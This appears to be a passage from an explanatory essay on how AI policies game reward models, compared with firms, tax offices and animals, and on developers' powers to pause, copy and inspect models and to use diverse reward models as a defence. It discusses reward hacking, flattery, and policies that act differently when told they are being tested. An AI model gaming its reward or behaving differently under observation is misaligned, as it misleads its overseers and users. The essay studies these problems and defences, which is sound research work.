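One such condition is selection among many regulators. Suppose 100 firms each use a different measure to judge their staff, and each measure has an independent 10% chance of ruining its firm. About ten firms fail, and the survivors can take their customers and learn from their mistakes. If all 100 used the same measure, the expected number of failures would still be ten, but there would be a 10% chance that every firm failed at once. Using different measures therefore makes the market much safer, even if individual firms are no better at containing proxies.

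Another is weak optimization. Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) point out in *The sterile society* that for most of history, poor information and slow transactions limited how hard anyone could pursue a proxy. A medieval merchant may have wanted profit as much as a modern one, but he and his rivals had only crude ways to find opportunities. Gaming would therefore have built up slowly, leaving regulators more time to correct their proxies.

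Agents' limited ability may also have protected the people who judge them. The management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu describes a salesperson who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. With $4 million of sales spread evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she arranges to close every sale in the same quarter, she earns $650,000 for the same work. The firm can close this loophole, but she may find another, because she probably understands selling better than her employer does, which is why it hired her. Moldoveanu suggests that regulators hire former agents or outside experts, or give agents a stake in the business, but thinks that none of these is safe against a sufficiently clever agent.

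John and colleagues reply that clever agents can sometimes help contain a race, as when athletes' organizations ban doping. Greater ability may therefore worsen a race or help contain it, but it is hard to see why a policy in ordinary training would help limit its own gaming.

Finally, the people being judged often share part of the goal. Most doctors want to diagnose heart attacks correctly whether or not a hospital rewards them for it. The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers note that people usually infer what an instruction is for. A child who is told to put a tablet down, and who puts it on the table and keeps watching, knows what the parent meant. The parent can close this kind of loophole by appealing to that shared understanding, but this wouldn't work on a machine that only optimizes a score. A modern chatbot can often work out what its user means, but the algorithm that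 trains it still optimizes the score.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare aligning AI to writing contracts, which can't cover everything that might happen. Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A reward model has no such backing during a training run unless developers provide it.

### How the conditions compare

The table compares AI developers with two of the regulators whose success might serve as a precedent.

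| Condition | Peahens | Tax offices | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing regulators | Very many | Usually one per country | A handful train the most capable models |
| Usual result of a failed proxy | One female has weaker offspring | Lost revenue | A wasted training run, or harm after release |
| Agents' ability | Changes over generations | Some have expert advisers | Grows quickly from one model to the next |
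| Penalty for detected gaming | Rejection | Fines or prosecution | A lower score in training |
| Power over agents | Can refuse to mate | Can inspect and fine | Can copy, pause, inspect and retrain a policy |

AI developers whose models become useless will lose customers, but this competition selects for models that customers like, which may include models that flatter them. There are also so few developers that selection acts on little variety. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that their proxies may fail in similar ways.

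Most failures of reward models have been recoverable so far, because developers could collect new judgments and retrain the policy. Regulators have always learned from failures of this kind. Christiano worries that many automated systems might fail together, leaving people unable to recover. Evolution and markets offer little guidance about such a failure, because they adapt after an extinction or a bankruptcy only if other species or firms survive.

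Researchers disagree about how far findings on human agents apply to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' theory of agents is the right framework, because AI agents can have information that their overseers lack and may secretly pursue goals of their own. Carlier and Davidson also see the resemblance in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, but conclude that the findings don't transfer easily. Economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than the people they work for, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. Both views can be right, because a theory may describe a problem correctly without showing how large it will be.

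A regulator doesn't need to match its agents at everything. Patients judge a surgeon partly by whether they recover, and a simple program can check a calculation that no human could have done. The precedents are therefore much more encouraging for tasks where checking stays easy as agents improve than for long reports or strategic advice, where a more capable policy might make mistakes that its judges can't see.

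Penalties may work on a policy even though it has no money to lose. A soybean plant's sanctions reduce the number of unproductive bacteria in its roots, and those bacteria have no money to lose either. Similarly, a lower score changes a policy during training whether or not the policy minds. But the judge has to detect the gaming, and a lower score can no longer change the policy once training has ended. A threat of later punishment would deter a policy only if its training had made it responsive to such threats.

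### What developers can do to a policy

Developers can make an exact copy of a policy and change one detail of its situation, which no peahen can do with a peacock and no tax office can do with a taxpayer. To learn how people respond to threats of an audit, the Danish tax authority had to compare thousands of different taxpayers. A developer can give identical copies of a policy the same task with and without a sentence about being tested, so any consistent difference in their behavior must come from that sentence.

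Developers can also pause a policy for as long as it takes to correct its reward model, and restart from an earlier version to remove tricks it has learned, whereas a tax office can't make accountants forget a loophole. They can record everything a policy writes and examine the computations inside it, though they don't yet understand these well enough to be sure of finding every trick. Even so, these powers could make up for several disadvantages AI training has compared with the precedents. Developers don't have to think faster than a policy they can stop, and they may learn more from rerunning a failure than an institution learns from a scandal.

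Developers' powers to copy, recall and inspect a policy have limits. Copying a policy for release also copies its flaws, so a trick that works on one user's instructions may appear in millions of conversations at once. Developers can recall a model that runs on their own computers, but not one that other people have downloaded. And if developers keep retraining a policy until it passes inspection, the inspection becomes part of the arms race.

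Competition may also stop developers from using these powers. A developer that pauses for a month to collect careful human judgments may fall behind its rivals, much as Princeton suffered when it deflated its grades and other universities didn't. Tax offices can't pause taxpayers, but they don't lose them to a faster competitor when an audit takes longer.

### Diversity as a defence

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose keeping a diverse and changing pool of agents and proxies as a more general defence. They point to the brain, where separate circuits drive eating, drinking and mating. Each drive is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and the drives serve fitness better in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction.

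A population of computer programs that play rock-paper-scissors against one another illustrates the benefit of diversity. If every program plays rock, one that always plays paper will win every game and take over. Scissors will then replace paper, and rock will replace scissors, without the programs getting any better at the game. If the three strategies are equally common, none of them has an advantage, and only something new can spread, such as predicting an opponent's next move. A policy trained against a single reward model is like a player that meets only rock. A varied and changing set of reward models might force it to write better answers, unless it finds a trick that works on all of them.

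Diversity also needs periods of separation. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite research in which groups solved problems better when people worked alone before combining their ideas, and they warn against sharing too much information early. They recommend AI systems with different objectives and ways of working, and caution against concentrating intelligence in one place. But their evidence comes mostly from analogies, so it doesn't show how much diversity AI training would need. Separation would also be hard, because developers train on much of the same text and quickly adopt one another's methods.

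John and colleagues largely welcome the proposal. They still regard a combined score as a single proxy, but agree that combining measures can slow the proxy's failure. They also take seriously the idea that a regulator could give up ranking everything consistently. An animal might prefer one food when it is thirsty and another when it is hungry, with no fixed ranking of the two. They cite work by Dulberg and colleagues (2023) in which artificial agents with several separate goals explored more and coped better with changing environments.

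John and colleagues suggest two ways to apply this. A regulator could keep each proxy long enough for agents to improve on it but replace it before they learn to game it. It could also divide agents into teams, each with its own proxy, and limit contact between them. Similarly, AI developers could train several policies against different reward models and compare their answers. If only one policy pads its answers, its reward model may overvalue length. John and colleagues doubt that any single strategy will be best everywhere. They also recommend relying on people's own motivation where possible, but this is harder with a policy whose dispositions come from the training itself.

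Strong optimization tends to destroy the variety that this defence needs. Yong and colleagues call this hyperselection, meaning selection for a proxy so intense that nearly everyone converges on a few strategies. In football, they cite Arsenal, which won the 2025–26 Premier League with more goals from corners and other set pieces than any other team in Europe's top five leagues. Critics accused the team of killing the game. Academics similarly drift towards safe papers that add to their publication counts. In each case the proxy may rise for years while unusual approaches disappear, and people would need those approaches if conditions changed.

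Yong and colleagues consider AI the most advanced engine of hyperselection so far, because the results of one round of optimization feed into the next. For example, a recommendation system promotes posts that get clicks, people write more posts like them, and the system learns from those. If they are right, the argument from precedent is undermined, since older systems contained their proxies partly because of delays and variety that AI removes. But the paper relies mainly on examples and critics' complaints, and doesn't measure how much variety each field has lost or how much of that loss proxies caused.

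Convergence isn't always harmful, and engineers design machine learning models to converge quickly on solutions that perform well. If a program has to sort a list correctly, it hardly matters that every policy writes it the same way. Variety matters more when a shared weakness could go unnoticed, as in medical advice or safety research. To preserve variety in those areas, developers would have to keep training and using some policies that score slightly worse on the current proxy, which competition discourages.
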